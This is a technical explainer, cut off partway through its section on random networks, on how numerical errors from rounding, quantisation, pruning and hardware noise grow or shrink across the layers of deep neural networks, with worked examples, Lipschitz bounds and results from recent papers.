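# How errors grow or shrink through the layers of a deep neural network

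## How an error changes from layer to layer

A deep neural network computes its output in many successive layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, multiplies it by matrices of weights fixed by training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new vector, called the hidden state, to the next layer. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and passes on 768 numbers for each word or piece of a word. Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba released in 2025, has 64 layers.

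Each layer works from the output of the one before, so an error in one layer usually carries into the next. If the third layer's output is slightly wrong, the fourth layer's output will be wrong too, by a larger or smaller amount. The fourth layer may also add its own error. By the end of the network, the original error may have disappeared or grown large enough to make the output useless.

The *error* at a layer is the difference between the layer's actual output and the output it would have had without the disturbance. Its size is the length of this difference vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The *gain* is the factor by which a layer multiplies the size of the error it receives. *Fresh error* is new error that a layer introduces itself.

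Most deep networks today do not compute each hidden state from scratch. They update the previous one:

h(l+1) = h(l) + s·F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state after l layers, and F is the *branch*, the part of the layer that computes the update. The number s is the *branch scale*, which is 1 in most transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The path that carries h(l) forward unchanged is the *residual connection*, and the running sum that all the branches add to is the *residual stream*. An error in h(l) passes through the residual connection unchanged and also affects what the branch computes. If the error changes the branch's output only slightly, the layer's gain stays close to one, and a smaller s brings it closer.

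Updates that pile up can make the hidden state very large, so networks also use *normalisation*, which rescales a hidden state to a fixed size. The variant RMSNorm divides the vector by the root-mean-square of its entries, so it turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into the same vector, about (0.85, 1.13). LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries first. *Pre-norm* networks normalise the input of each branch but not the residual stream itself, while *post-norm* networks normalise the sum after the branch has added to the stream. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) shows that RMSNorm removes the part of a small error that points along the hidden state and divides the rest by the root-mean-square size of that state. In a pre-norm network, this changes only the error that enters the branch, and the residual stream still carries the full original error.

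### Where the errors come from

Some errors enter only with the input, such as a speck of dirt on a camera lens, a misspelt word or a change computed by an attacker. These alter the first hidden state, and the later layers then apply their usual operations to slightly different numbers. Other errors enter at every layer, because each layer's stored weights and arithmetic are imperfect.

Rounding is the most common of these. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so it replaces the result of each operation with the nearest number it can store. In the 16-bit format FP16, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, as Jaca and colleagues note. *Quantisation* is deliberate, much coarser rounding. Engineers use it to save memory, storing weights or hidden states with eight, four or even two bits each. Four bits allow only sixteen different values. If the allowed values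 are a step Δ apart, the rounding error can fall anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, and its root-mean-square size is Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) uses this figure to convert bits into noise. It counts every weight matrix, and every hidden vector that enters a multiplication, as a separate source of this error, so a single layer can contribute several.

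Pruning sets some of the weights to zero so that the network needs less memory or computation. The error is whatever the deleted weights would have contributed to the layer's output. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (Basu, Basu and Deb, 2026) bounds this error by the size of the layer's input times the operator norm of the matrix of deleted weights, the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch any vector.

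Hardware adds errors too. Analogue chips represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages or light intensities, and *Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness* (2024) traces part of their noise to temperature, supply voltages and laser sources. When many neurons (the units of a layer) share a power supply or laser, they all receive the same disturbance at once. Digital memory is less noisy, but radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a stored bit. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, work out how much damage a flipped bit does in different number formats. A floating-point weight is most vulnerable in its exponent, where one flipped bit can turn 0.001 into something like 10,000.

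### The recursion and its three regimes

Write e(l) for the size of the error after l layers. Suppose that every layer has the same gain g and adds the same amount n of fresh error. Then

e(l+1) = g·e(l) + n

Applying this twice gives g²·e(0) + g·n + n, and each further layer multiplies everything so far by g and adds another n. After L layers the fresh errors form a geometric series, n(1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1)), and the total is

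e(L) = g^L·e(0) + n·(g^L − 1)/(g − 1)

When g = 1, the fraction is undefined, but the series has L equal terms, so e(L) = e(0) + nL. If the input changes but the hardware is perfect, n is zero and only the first term remains.

Bacellar and colleagues call the formula's three cases attenuating, critical and exploding. When the gain is below one, each layer shrinks the error it receives, and the total error levels off at n/(1 − g) as depth increases. When the gain is exactly one, each layer passes on the error it receives at the same size and adds its own. When the gain is above one, the error grows exponentially with depth.

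If each of 50 layers multiplies the error it receives by g and adds a new error of 1, and the input has no error, the final error is about 9.95 at g = 0.9, 50 at g = 1 and 1,164 at g = 1.1. At g = 0.9, more layers would never raise the error above 10. Noisy analogue hardware is a physical example of the case where g is below 1. *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (2021) reports that noise in fully connected networks generally accumulates only up to a limit, and that it does not accumulate at all when the neurons' activation functions have a slope below one.

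The effect of a gain slightly above or below one depends on the number of layers. A gain of 1.01 is in the exploding regime, but after 50 layers it gives an error of 64.5, far closer to the critical 50 than to 1,164. If the gain in a network of L layers is written as g = 1 + c/L, then for large L the product g^L approaches e^c, and the accumulated fresh error approaches nL·(e^c − 1)/c. The factor multiplying nL is 1.72 at c = 1 and 0.63 at c = −1, so the final error stays within a factor of two of the critical value as long as the gain differs from one by no more than about 1/L. This range is 0.98 to 1.02 for 50 layers and 0.999 to 1.001 for 1,000 layers. With 1,000 layers, a gain of 1.01 is well outside the range, and the error reaches about 2.1 million, against 1,000 at the critical point.

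The same window exists for matrices. The blog post *Stabilizing Deep Neural Networks* considers a product of L matrices, each of which is the identity (the matrix that changes nothing) plus a random matrix times a small number. If the small number is 1/L, the product tends to a finite limit as L grows. If it is the larger 1/√L, the product still does not blow up, provided that the random matrices average out to about zero, because the random deviations partly cancel. Random errors also partly cancel, but the recursion above does not include this effect.

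### Coherent and independent errors

Adding sizes, as in g·e(l) + n, is correct only if the fresh error points in the same direction as the error it joins. Such errors are *coherent*. For two arbitrary error vectors a and b, the squared size of the sum is

|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2 a·b

and the last term, the cross-term, is positive if the vectors agree in direction and negative if they oppose each other. If the fresh errors are independent of what came before and have an average of zero, the cross-term is zero on average, and the squares add instead of the sizes. Write E(l) for the root-mean-square size of the error. Then

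E(l+1)² = g²·E(l)² + n²

which has the solution E(L)² = g^(2L)·E(0)² + n²·(g^(2L) − 1)/(g² − 1). At g = 1 it becomes E(0)² + n²L. With no error at the start, the squared error grows in proportion to depth and the error itself as n√L. After 50 layers with n = 1 the error is about 7.1, where coherent errors would give 50.

| Gain per layer | Error after 50 layers, coherent | Error after 50 layers, independent |
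|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.95 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 1.01 | 64.5 | 9.2 |
| 1.1 | 1,164 | 256 |

The boundary between the regimes is the same whether or not the errors are independent. At a gain of 1.1, the errors in both columns grow by 10% per layer once the network is deep, and the coherent error stays about 4.6 times as large as the independent one. This ratio keeps growing with depth only at the critical point, where it grows as √L.

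The literature often describes the critical regime as one of "linear growth", but uses the phrase for two different laws. Bacellar and colleagues derive the recursion for the expected squared error that random bit flips cause, and conclude that the critical error grows linearly with depth. Since this result is for the squared error, the error itself grows as the square root of depth. A network four times as deep therefore has twice the error, whereas under the coherent recursion, where the size of the error itself grows linearly, it has four times the error. Tarawneh also finds linear growth for a squared quantity, the squared output error per unit of relative noise, and accordingly gives the error in a plain deep network an exponent of one half.

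Which law fits better depends on the source of the error. For ordinary rounding, good evidence comes from inside a single layer, where each output number is a sum of thousands of products and the computer rounds at every step. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) compares two error bounds for such a sum. The classical worst-case bound grows in proportion to the number of terms. A bound that Higham and Mary derived in 2019, which treats the rounding errors as independent with mean zero, grows with the square root of that number and matches observed errors far better. For 4,096 terms, the growth factors are 4,096 and 64.

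The condition of mean zero matters a great deal because a systematic error, or bias, does not cancel. Errors have a bias if a number format always rounds down or a badly chosen scale shifts all values the same way. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) drops the assumption of mean zero for this reason. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) points out that the errors of all layers add up in the stream of a residual network, where a structured bias keeps accumulating. Such a bias can arise when a few extremely large values distort the quantisation scale. Suppose each layer's fresh error has a random part of size 1 and a fixed bias of size 0.1. At g = 1, the random part grows to √L and the bias to 0.1·L after L layers. After 50 layers, the random part is 7.1 and the bias is 5. After 100 layers both are 10, and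 beyond that the bias is larger.

Errors can also be coherent across the neurons of one layer. In *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks*, Semenova, Porte and colleagues (2019) found that noise shared by many neurons does serious damage, while noise that affects each neuron separately is mostly negligible. This is because the next layer sums its inputs, which largely averages out separate disturbances but not shared ones. Coherence within a layer affects n, the amount of fresh error the layer passes on, and is separate from whether fresh errors add coherently from one layer to the next.

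### Gains that differ between layers

Real layers do not share one gain. Let layer l have gain g(l) and fresh error n(l). Unrolling the coherent recursion now gives

e(L) = g(1)·g(2)···g(L)·e(0) + the sum over all layers l of n(l)·g(l+1)·g(l+2)···g(L)

An error in the input passes through the gain of every layer, while a fresh error from layer l passes only through the gains of the layers after it. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves an upper bound of the same form for residual networks, in which each later layer contributes a factor 1 + K. The 1 comes from the residual connection, and K limits how strongly the branch can respond. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured a gain and a fresh error for every layer of quantised Qwen3 models, both in squared form and relative to the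 size of the hidden state. When they applied the recursion to these values from the first layer on, the result closely matched the error they observed. The recursion can therefore describe real models, at least when the values are measured separately for every layer.

To summarise many gains in one figure, one has to average their logarithms, because gains multiply. Suppose the gains alternate between 0.5 and 1.5. Their ordinary average is 1, which suggests the critical regime. But each pair of layers multiplies the error by 0.75, and after 50 layers less than a thousandth of the initial error is left. The average log gain,

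λ = (ln g(1) + ln g(2) + … + ln g(L))/L

gives the right answer, since the product of all the gains is exactly e^(λL). Here it is −0.14.

This average is known as the *Lyapunov exponent*, a term from the study of chaotic systems. A negative value means attenuation, zero is critical, and a positive value means exponential growth. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) relates it to the squared gain χ, which theorists of random networks usually compute, by λ = ½ ln χ. A squared gain of 1.21 therefore corresponds to a gain of 1.1 and an exponent of 0.095. The exponent was originally defined as a limit over infinitely many steps. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that this limit does not exist for transformers, because they have a finite number of layers, and that only an average over finitely many layers makes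 sense. Transformers usually have between 6 and about 100 layers, according to Farid (2026) in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. Over so few layers, a small positive exponent is not a concern. In a 50-layer network, exponents between −0.02 and 0.02 correspond to the same near-critical window as before.

The exponent determines how much an error in the input grows or shrinks, but the effect of errors introduced at each layer also depends on the order of the layers. In a network with 25 layers of gain 1.2 and 25 of gain 1/1.2, the gains multiply to one, so the exponent is zero. If each layer introduces an error of 1, the final error is about 11 when the amplifying layers come first and about 1,038 when they come last, because no later layers then shrink the amplified errors.

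In a 50-layer network, an error from the first layer is multiplied by the gains of the 49 later layers, while an error from the last layer is not multiplied at all. These extra multiplications enlarge the early error only if the gains multiply to more than one. At a constant gain of 1.1, the first layer's error grows by a factor of 107, and the first ten layers together account for 62% of the final error. At a gain of 0.9, the first layer's error shrinks to 0.6% of its original size, and the last ten layers account for 65% of the final error.

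Measurements in GPT-2 Small cast some doubt on one explanation for why compressing early layers does more harm than compressing late ones. Basu and colleagues, who found this pattern, attribute it to the product of the later gains. But all the gains they measured between layers in GPT-2 Small were below one, so by the recursion an early error should shrink the most. Yet severe compression of a single weight matrix in the first layer raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 23 to about 460,000. The fresh error from that matrix may be enormous, and the gains, which Basu and colleagues measured with small injected errors, may not hold for an error of this size.

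### Absolute and relative error

An error of size 1 is serious in a hidden state of size 2 and trivial in one of size 1,000. The *relative error* is the size of the error divided by the size of the hidden state that carries it. A layer multiplies the relative error by its relative gain, which is the absolute gain divided by the factor by which the hidden state grows. If a layer multiplies the error by 1.5 and the hidden state by 2, its relative gain is 0.75, so the layer is exploding in absolute terms but attenuating in relative terms.

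In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, for example, the hidden state grows about elevenfold while the error grows about five and a half times, so the relative error halves. These figures are square roots of the squared quantities that Basu and colleagues report. They attribute the model's low relative gains to the hidden state outgrowing the error, not to normalisation damping the error.

In residual networks, absolute and relative error differ systematically because the residual stream tends to grow as branches add to it. If the updates are independent and of equal size, the hidden state grows as the square root of depth. Independent errors introduced at each layer, with an absolute gain of one, also accumulate as the square root of depth, so the relative error stays constant. Papers can therefore show either a steady rise or a flat line for such a network, depending on whether they plot absolute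 or relative error.

Relative error is more useful than absolute error for most language models. These models normalise the last hidden state before computing the scores of possible next words, so only the state's direction affects the scores. Absolute error is the natural choice when the size of the hidden state carries information, or in proofs that track an error through layers that do not normalise.

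### Worst-case and typical gain

A layer stretches errors in some directions and shrinks them in others, so the single gain used so far is a simplification. The layer's *Jacobian*, its matrix of derivatives, maps a small error in the input to the resulting error in the output. A matrix scales vectors along certain perpendicular directions by factors called its singular values.

The *worst-case gain* is the largest gain in any direction, which for small errors is the largest singular value. The *typical gain* is the root-mean-square gain for an error in a random direction, which equals the root-mean-square of all the singular values. Jaca and colleagues compute both for parts of a trained language model. Their "isotropic expansion" is the square of the typical gain.

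A layer's worst-case gain can be above 1 while its typical gain is below 1. Consider a layer with hidden states of 1,000 numbers that multiplies an error by 10 in one direction and by 0.9 in the other 999. Its worst-case gain is 10, and its typical gain is √((100 + 999·0.81)/1000), or about 0.95. A guarantee against every possible error has to use the worst-case gain, while the typical gain is the right one for estimating the effect of random rounding noise.

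Typical and worst-case growth are easy to confuse. Bacellar and colleagues give a recursion for the expected squared error, which is a typical quantity, but they describe its gain as a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on the gain in any direction. This overstates the growth unless a layer stretches all directions equally.

Experiments often measure the gain for the error that is actually present. Zhou and colleagues, for example, pass the quantised model's hidden state through a layer of the original model and compare the result with the original output. This gain cannot exceed the worst-case gain, but it can be well above or below the typical gain because quantisation error does not have to point in a random direction.

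### What one number per layer leaves out

A scalar gain ignores direction, but the way gains combine across layers depends on it. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate of an error by 10 and divides the second by 10, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a worst-case gain of 10, and multiplying these gives 100, but the two layers together leave the error unchanged, so their joint gain is 1. Multiplying the typical gains, which are about 7.1 each, also gives too high a result, about 50.

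Multiplying the typical gains of individual layers can also underestimate their combined gain. For example, a layer might stretch one direction out of 1,000 by a factor of 10 and shrink the rest by a factor of 0.9. If this layer is applied twice, the product of the typical gains is 0.91, but the typical gain of the pair is 3.3, because the first pass increases the share of a random error that lies in the direction the second pass stretches most.

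Farid measured how much this matters in Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 12 layers. Training made the individual layers stretch errors more strongly, but it also made the most stretched directions of successive layers line up less closely. The logarithm of the largest gain through the whole trained network was only 22% of the sum of the logarithms of the individual layers' largest gains. The network could enlarge an error at most about a thousandfold, while the product of its layers' largest gains was more than ten trillion. This result comes from one small model with inputs of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

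In a language model, an error at one token can also spread to all later ones, because the attention part of a transformer layer combines the hidden states of different tokens. Jaca and colleagues found that the worst-case gain of attention over a whole text rises roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so no single worst-case gain per layer can hold for both short and long inputs.

The second omission is the correlation between errors. The coherent recursion assumes that inherited and fresh errors fully agree, while the squared recursion assumes they are uncorrelated. In trained networks the two can oppose each other, so the total error can grow less than either recursion predicts. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, compared a quantised Qwen3-32B with the original and measured the cross-term between the error entering each layer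 and the error in that layer's update. Over the first 48 layers, the cross-term was negative overall and cancelled about half of what the update errors would otherwise have added to the squared error. With random weights the cross-term was almost zero, at most 0.16% of the update term in any layer, so the cancellation comes from training.

*When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) shows that correcting errors layer by layer can make the result worse, because removing the error inherited from earlier layers leaves nothing to cancel the new error the current layer adds.

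However, some of this cancellation may come from how the errors are counted. The update error of Chen and colleagues includes both the layer's fresh rounding error and the branch's response to the error it inherits. If the branch responds by subtracting part of that inherited error, the effect can be recorded as either a negative correlation or a gain below one. Zhou and colleagues count the branch's response as part of the gain, and in their accounts the remaining cross-terms are small enough to drop. The two groups' results do not contradict each other, though they may also differ because the groups used different model sizes and quantisation methods.

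Finally, the gain can depend on the size of the error, and the Jacobian describes only small errors. The ReLU, a common activation function, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. If its correct input is 2, an error of −1 comes out as −1, a gain of 1, but an error of −5 comes out as −2, a gain of 0.4. Normalisation also limits errors. Two hidden states of size 1 are at most 2 apart, and about 1.4 apart if their directions are unrelated. An error can therefore grow exponentially only while it is small. Once it is about as large as the hidden state, it cannot grow much more, and the output is usually already wrong.

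Below that ceiling, the constant-gain assumption can hold well. Jaca and colleagues disturbed the input of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model by different amounts and found that the error in the middle layers was proportional to the initial disturbance raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. An exponent of 1 would mean that the gain does not depend on the size of the disturbance. For the smallest disturbances, the error stayed at a constant level no matter how little they changed the input. That level matched the spacing of FP16 numbers, because the error from rounding had become larger than the error they introduced.

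## Worst-case bounds on the gain

The usual tool for bounding a layer's worst-case gain is the Lipschitz constant. A layer f has the Lipschitz bound K if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·|x − y|

for every pair of inputs x and y, and the smallest such K is its *Lipschitz constant*. If x is the correct input and y the disturbed one, the left side is the error after the layer and |x − y| is the error before it, so the gain cannot exceed K. This holds for errors of any size and for every hidden state the layer could receive. The largest singular value of the Jacobian, in contrast, limits only small errors around one particular hidden state.

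For multiplication by a weight matrix, the Lipschitz constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is also its operator norm. The ReLU has a constant of 1, because it never moves two numbers further apart. These bounds multiply through depth just as gains do, so for L layers

e(L) ≤ K(1)·K(2)···K(L)·e(0)

Fifty layers with a Lipschitz constant of 2 each have a combined bound of 2^50, or about 10^15, the product of their constants. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that the exact constant of a whole network is computationally hard to find. Researchers therefore usually settle for upper bounds such as this product.

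### Why the product is too large

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) warn in *LipNeXt* that the product "can be very loose". The main reason is that the worst directions of successive layers need not line up.

The matrices A = [2, 0; 0, 0.5] and B = [1.25, 0.75; 0.75, 1.25], where a semicolon starts a new row, both have an operator norm of 2. A stretches errors most along (1, 0), and B stretches them most along (1, 1), 45 degrees away. Applying A and then B multiplies an error by [2.5, 0.375; 1.5, 0.625], whose norm is 2.99, while the product of the two norms is 4. The gap widens with depth. If A and B alternate for 50 layers, the true worst-case gain is about 1.2 × 10^11, and the product of the norms is more than 9,000 times larger. Farid compared the two quantities in Pythia-160M and found an even wider gap after only 12 layers.

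The product is also computed as if every ReLU passed its error on, although a ReLU with a negative input blocks small errors. It combines the worst hidden state for one layer with the worst for the next, even if no input to the network produces both.

The product can be exact for orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect vectors. All their singular values are 1, so they scale every direction equally, and alignment between layers doesn't matter.

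### Residual layers

In a residual layer, a small error e becomes e + Je, where J is the Jacobian of the branch, including the branch scale. Let r be the operator norm of J. The vector Je is then at most r times as long as e, so

(1 − r)·|e| ≤ |e + Je| ≤ (1 + r)·|e|

The gain is therefore at most 1 + r. If r is below one, the gain is also at least 1 − r, so the layer cannot erase any small error completely.

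With r = 0.1 in each of 50 layers, these limits allow a total gain anywhere between 0.005 and 117. The gain is 0.005 if every branch subtracts a tenth of the error, and 117 if every branch adds a tenth. If every branch's response is a tenth of the error's size but perpendicular to it, each layer's gain is √1.01 and the total is 1.28. The norm of the branch therefore does not determine whether errors grow or shrink. Because 1 + r is never below one, the upper bound also cannot be used to prove that a network attenuates errors.

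The bound is more useful when the branch scale shrinks with depth. If s = 1/L and each unscaled branch has a norm of at most b, the bound on the total gain stays below e^b at any depth. For 100 layers with b = 1, it is 2.7. With s = 1/√L, it is 13,781, because a worst-case bound does not include the partial cancellation between random branches.

### Bounds on rounding error in transformers

Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, applies the 1 + r bound to rounding in pre-norm transformers. Let n(l) be the size of the fresh error from layer l and r(l) the norm of its branch's Jacobian. The theorem is

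e(L) ≤ the sum over all layers l of n(l)·(1 + r(l+1))·(1 + r(l+2))···(1 + r(L))

This has the form of the coherent recursion with unequal gains, except that every gain is now an upper limit. It leaves out terms proportional to the square of the machine precision (the relative rounding error of a single operation). Baek divides both sides by the size of the final hidden state to get a relative error.

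The fresh error comes from rounding in attention, rounding in LayerNorm and everything else. In attention, rounding errors in the scores pass through the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights that sum to one. The norm of the softmax's Jacobian is at most ½. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of the hidden state's entries, so its rounding error can be large when the entries are nearly equal. Adding a small constant ε to the variance before dividing limits this error.

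The theorem holds for any r. For r below one, Baek also bounds the *condition number* of the layer stack, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, by the product of (1 + r)/(1 − r) over all layers. This limits how unevenly the stack can stretch different directions. For 12 layers with r = 0.1, the condition number is at most 11 and the gain is at most 3.1. With r = 0.5, the limits are 531,441 for the condition number and 130 for the gain. Baek presents the factor 1 + r as a first-order simplification of (1 + r)/(1 − r), but to first order that ratio is 1 + 2r. The theorem does not depend on this argument, because 1 + r bounds the gain directly.

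In a synthetic test with six residual layers and eight values of r, the measured amplification always stayed below the bound. The bound is proved, so this mostly checks the set-up. The tests on GPT-2 are more informative. Baek ran the model in two 16-bit formats, compared the results with a 32-bit run, and replaced the quantities in the theorem with estimates that take little compute. Over 18 runs, the predicted error had an average correlation of 0.37 with the actual error. Without the downstream factors the correlation was 0.21, and including them improved the prediction in 17 of the 18 runs.

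The later layers' gains help predict the error, but a correlation of 0.37 explains only about 14% of the variation. It also does not show whether the bound is close to the actual error, since a bound a million times too large could have the same correlation.

Baek also recomputed one layer at a time in 32 bits to see which layers contributed most to the error. The estimates put 64% of pairs of layers in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. They also helped somewhat during training. With 24 changes allowed, raising ε in layers chosen using the estimates kept the largest relative error to 0.0031 on average, compared with 0.0085 for randomly chosen layers. The average final error hardly differed, at 0.00124 and 0.00128.

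Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, derive a bound using only the weights and an assumption about how fast the residual stream grows. They count the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer as separate residual blocks, so L layers give 2L blocks, and they assume that all blocks of the same kind have identical weights. They measure an error by its largest entry at any token.

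With this measure, their limit on the gain of attention does not depend on the number of tokens. Jaca and colleagues measured the length of the whole error instead, and found a worst-case gain that rises with the square root of the number of tokens. If attention copies one token's error to n tokens, the error's largest entry stays the same, but its total length grows by a factor of √n.

Attention scores are products of two vectors that both depend on the hidden states, so without normalisation the bound on attention's gain contains the square of the input's size, and the bound on its fresh error contains the cube. RMSNorm limits the size of every branch's input, so these factors become constants and the residual stream can grow at most linearly with depth. The bound on each branch still contains the weight norms. It also depends on the size of the residual stream because RMSNorm divides by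 that size, so an error of a given size affects the branch more when the stream is smaller.

If the residual stream grows at least as fast as m^v, where m is the number of blocks so far, the gain of block m is at most 1 + k/m^v. The constant k depends on the weight norms and the width of the network. How fast the product of these bounds grows with depth depends on v.

| Growth of the residual stream | Growth of the bound | Factor for 96 blocks and k = 1 |
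|---|---|---|
| None (v = 0) | e^(2kL) | 5 × 10^41 |
| Square root of depth (v = ½) | e^(2k√(2L)) | 3 × 10^8 |
| Linear (v = 1) | (2L)^k | 96 |

In the first row, the bound grows exponentially with the number of identical blocks. Making k proportional to 1/(2L) would keep the amplification bounded in every case, but Budzinskiy and colleagues note that such small weights hinder training.

Scaling down the updates may not reduce k. If every update is half as large and the residual stream also shrinks by half, RMSNorm divides by a number half as large, so the relative error does not change. The tests mostly confirmed this, except where rescaling a pretrained model's updates made its residual stream grow differently.

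Budzinskiy and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and therefore 96 blocks. k was far above 1, and the weight norms it depends on were 30 to 100 times larger in the pretrained model than in a randomly initialised one. They call the resulting bound "practically vacuous". They measured the actual rounding errors by comparing 32-bit with 64-bit runs on 100 texts of 1,024 tokens. In the random model, the error grew more slowly than exponentially, as predicted, but also much more slowly than the bound. In the pretrained model, the absolute error grew exponentially at a low rate, whereas the theory had predicted polynomial growth. They think this is probably because trained weights differ in size from layer to layer, which violates the assumption that the blocks are identical.

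### Keeping the bound small

The most direct way to keep the bound small is to limit the operator norm of every weight matrix during training. *Spectral normalisation* divides a matrix by its largest singular value, which also shrinks all the others. Newhouse and colleagues developed *spectral capping*, an approximate method for lowering only the singular values above a chosen maximum.

The optimiser Muon makes such limits easier to enforce, because each of its updates has a known maximum norm. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of an update, and λ the weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. If a matrix has norm w, its norm after the next step is at most w·(1 − λη) + η, so the norm cannot grow past 1/λ. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) multiplies such limits over all layers to bound the sensitivity of the whole network. With a weight decay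 of 0.1, however, each matrix can reach a norm of 10, so the bound for 12 matrices is 10^12.

In residual networks, limiting the weights is not enough. A branch that merely copies its input has a constant of 1, yet adding it to the residual connection doubles the error at every layer. Newhouse and colleagues therefore use a weighted average that Large and colleagues proposed in 2024:

h(l+1) = ((N − 1)/N)·h(l) + (1/N)·F(h(l))

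N is the number of layers. Since the two weights sum to one, the layer has a constant of at most 1 whenever the branch does.

Another approach is to build the branch so that it can only subtract. Hu and colleagues describe one such layer, introduced by Meunier and colleagues in 2022, that computes x − 2Aᵀσ(Ax)/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the operator norm of A and σ can be the ReLU. Its Jacobian is I − 2AᵀDA/‖A‖², where I is the identity and D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that records which ReLUs are active. The matrix AᵀDA/‖A‖² is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian therefore lie between −1 and 1, so the layer never enlarges an error. The 1 + r bound would allow a gain of 3, because the branch alone can have a norm of 2.

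Hu and colleagues use orthogonal weight matrices in image classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They avoid attention because its constant is hard to control. They combine information from different parts of an image by shifting some of the features by one position, which does not change the length of any error. Their networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this type had no more than 32 million. On the ImageNet benchmark, they raised certified accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly and with proven robustness, by up to 8% for disturbances of length 1.

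### Transformers with enforced bounds

Language models are harder to constrain because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. LipsFormer (Qi et al., 2023) was an early attempt. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes how it replaces LayerNorm, attention and the residual connection with versions that have finite constants. But LipsFormer does not limit the weights during training, so its bound can't be set in advance.

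Newhouse and colleagues limit the weights after every training step. They also remove normalisation, use the weighted residual layer and divide the attention scores by a larger number than usual. On a small task, predicting Shakespeare's text character by character, a three-layer model with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a lower loss than a larger standard model. They caution that the standard model may not have been well tuned.

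They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8, with capping | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |
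| LipsFormer | 10^130 | 30.1% | 61 |

A bound of 10 lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points and raised the perplexity from 27 to 156. The model that matched the standard one needed a bound of 10^264 and four times as much training text. That bound guarantees an output change below 1 only if the input disturbance is smaller than 10^−264, which is far below the smallest positive number that the 32-bit floating-point format can store (about 10^−45).

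The bound is so large partly because it combines two worst cases. Newhouse and colleagues first compute the largest hidden state that the weights could produce at each layer, then use this size to bound the gain of attention. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation (a number computed inside the network) exceeded 160, so the network was operating far from this worst case. This maximum does not measure the network's gain, however, since a network can have small activations and still be sensitive to small changes in them.

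### What a certificate guarantees

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score f(x), and K is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f. Changing the input by a distance d changes the score by at most K·d, so the decision cannot change if d is less than |f(x)|/K. Hu and colleagues call this distance the robustness radius. For a score of 0.5, the radius is 0.5 when K = 1, but when K = 10^264 it is 5 × 10^-265, which is too small to be useful.

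K is informative only relative to the score, because dividing all scores by ten also divides K by ten but leaves the radius unchanged. The certificate does not guarantee a correct decision. It covers only disturbances of the input, so rounding errors inside the network need a separate bound, such as the sum in Baek's theorem.

A large K may only reflect a crude bound, so it does not show that a network is fragile. To prove that a network strongly amplifies errors, you have to find an actual disturbance that grows. Still, a smaller bound can accompany greater robustness. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers with the same accuracy of about 45% but bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. Under deliberate attacks, the accuracy of the classifier with the smaller bound fell more slowly.

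## Random networks without residual connections

Worst-case bounds must cover every possible error, so they are often far too large. If the weights are random, as they are in every network before training, one can calculate an average gain instead. In a wide layer, much of the randomness averages out. Each neuron's input is a sum of so many independent terms that it is close to Gaussian (bell-shaped), so a single integral replaces a calculation over millions of weights. The gains in this section are typical values, and the theory gives them in squared form.

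### The average squared gain

Consider a network whose layers compute

h(l+1) = W·φ(h(l)) + b

where φ is the activation function. Each layer has N neurons. The entries of W are independent, with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and the biases b have mean zero and variance σ_b².

Suppose a small error adds δ_j to entry j of h(l). The activation function turns this into φ'(h_j)·δ_j, where φ' is its slope. Entry i of the next error is then the sum of W_ij·φ'(h_j)·δ_j over all j. The biases drop out because they are the same with and without the error. Squaring the sum produces cross-terms between different weights, which average to zero, while each squared weight averages σ_w²/N. Adding up the N entries gives an average squared error of σ_w² times the sum of φ'(h_j)²·δ_j². For an error in a random direction, δ_j² is unrelated to the slope at neuron j, so the average slope is enough:

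|e(l+1)|² = χ·|e(l)|², with χ = σ_w²·E[φ'(h)²]

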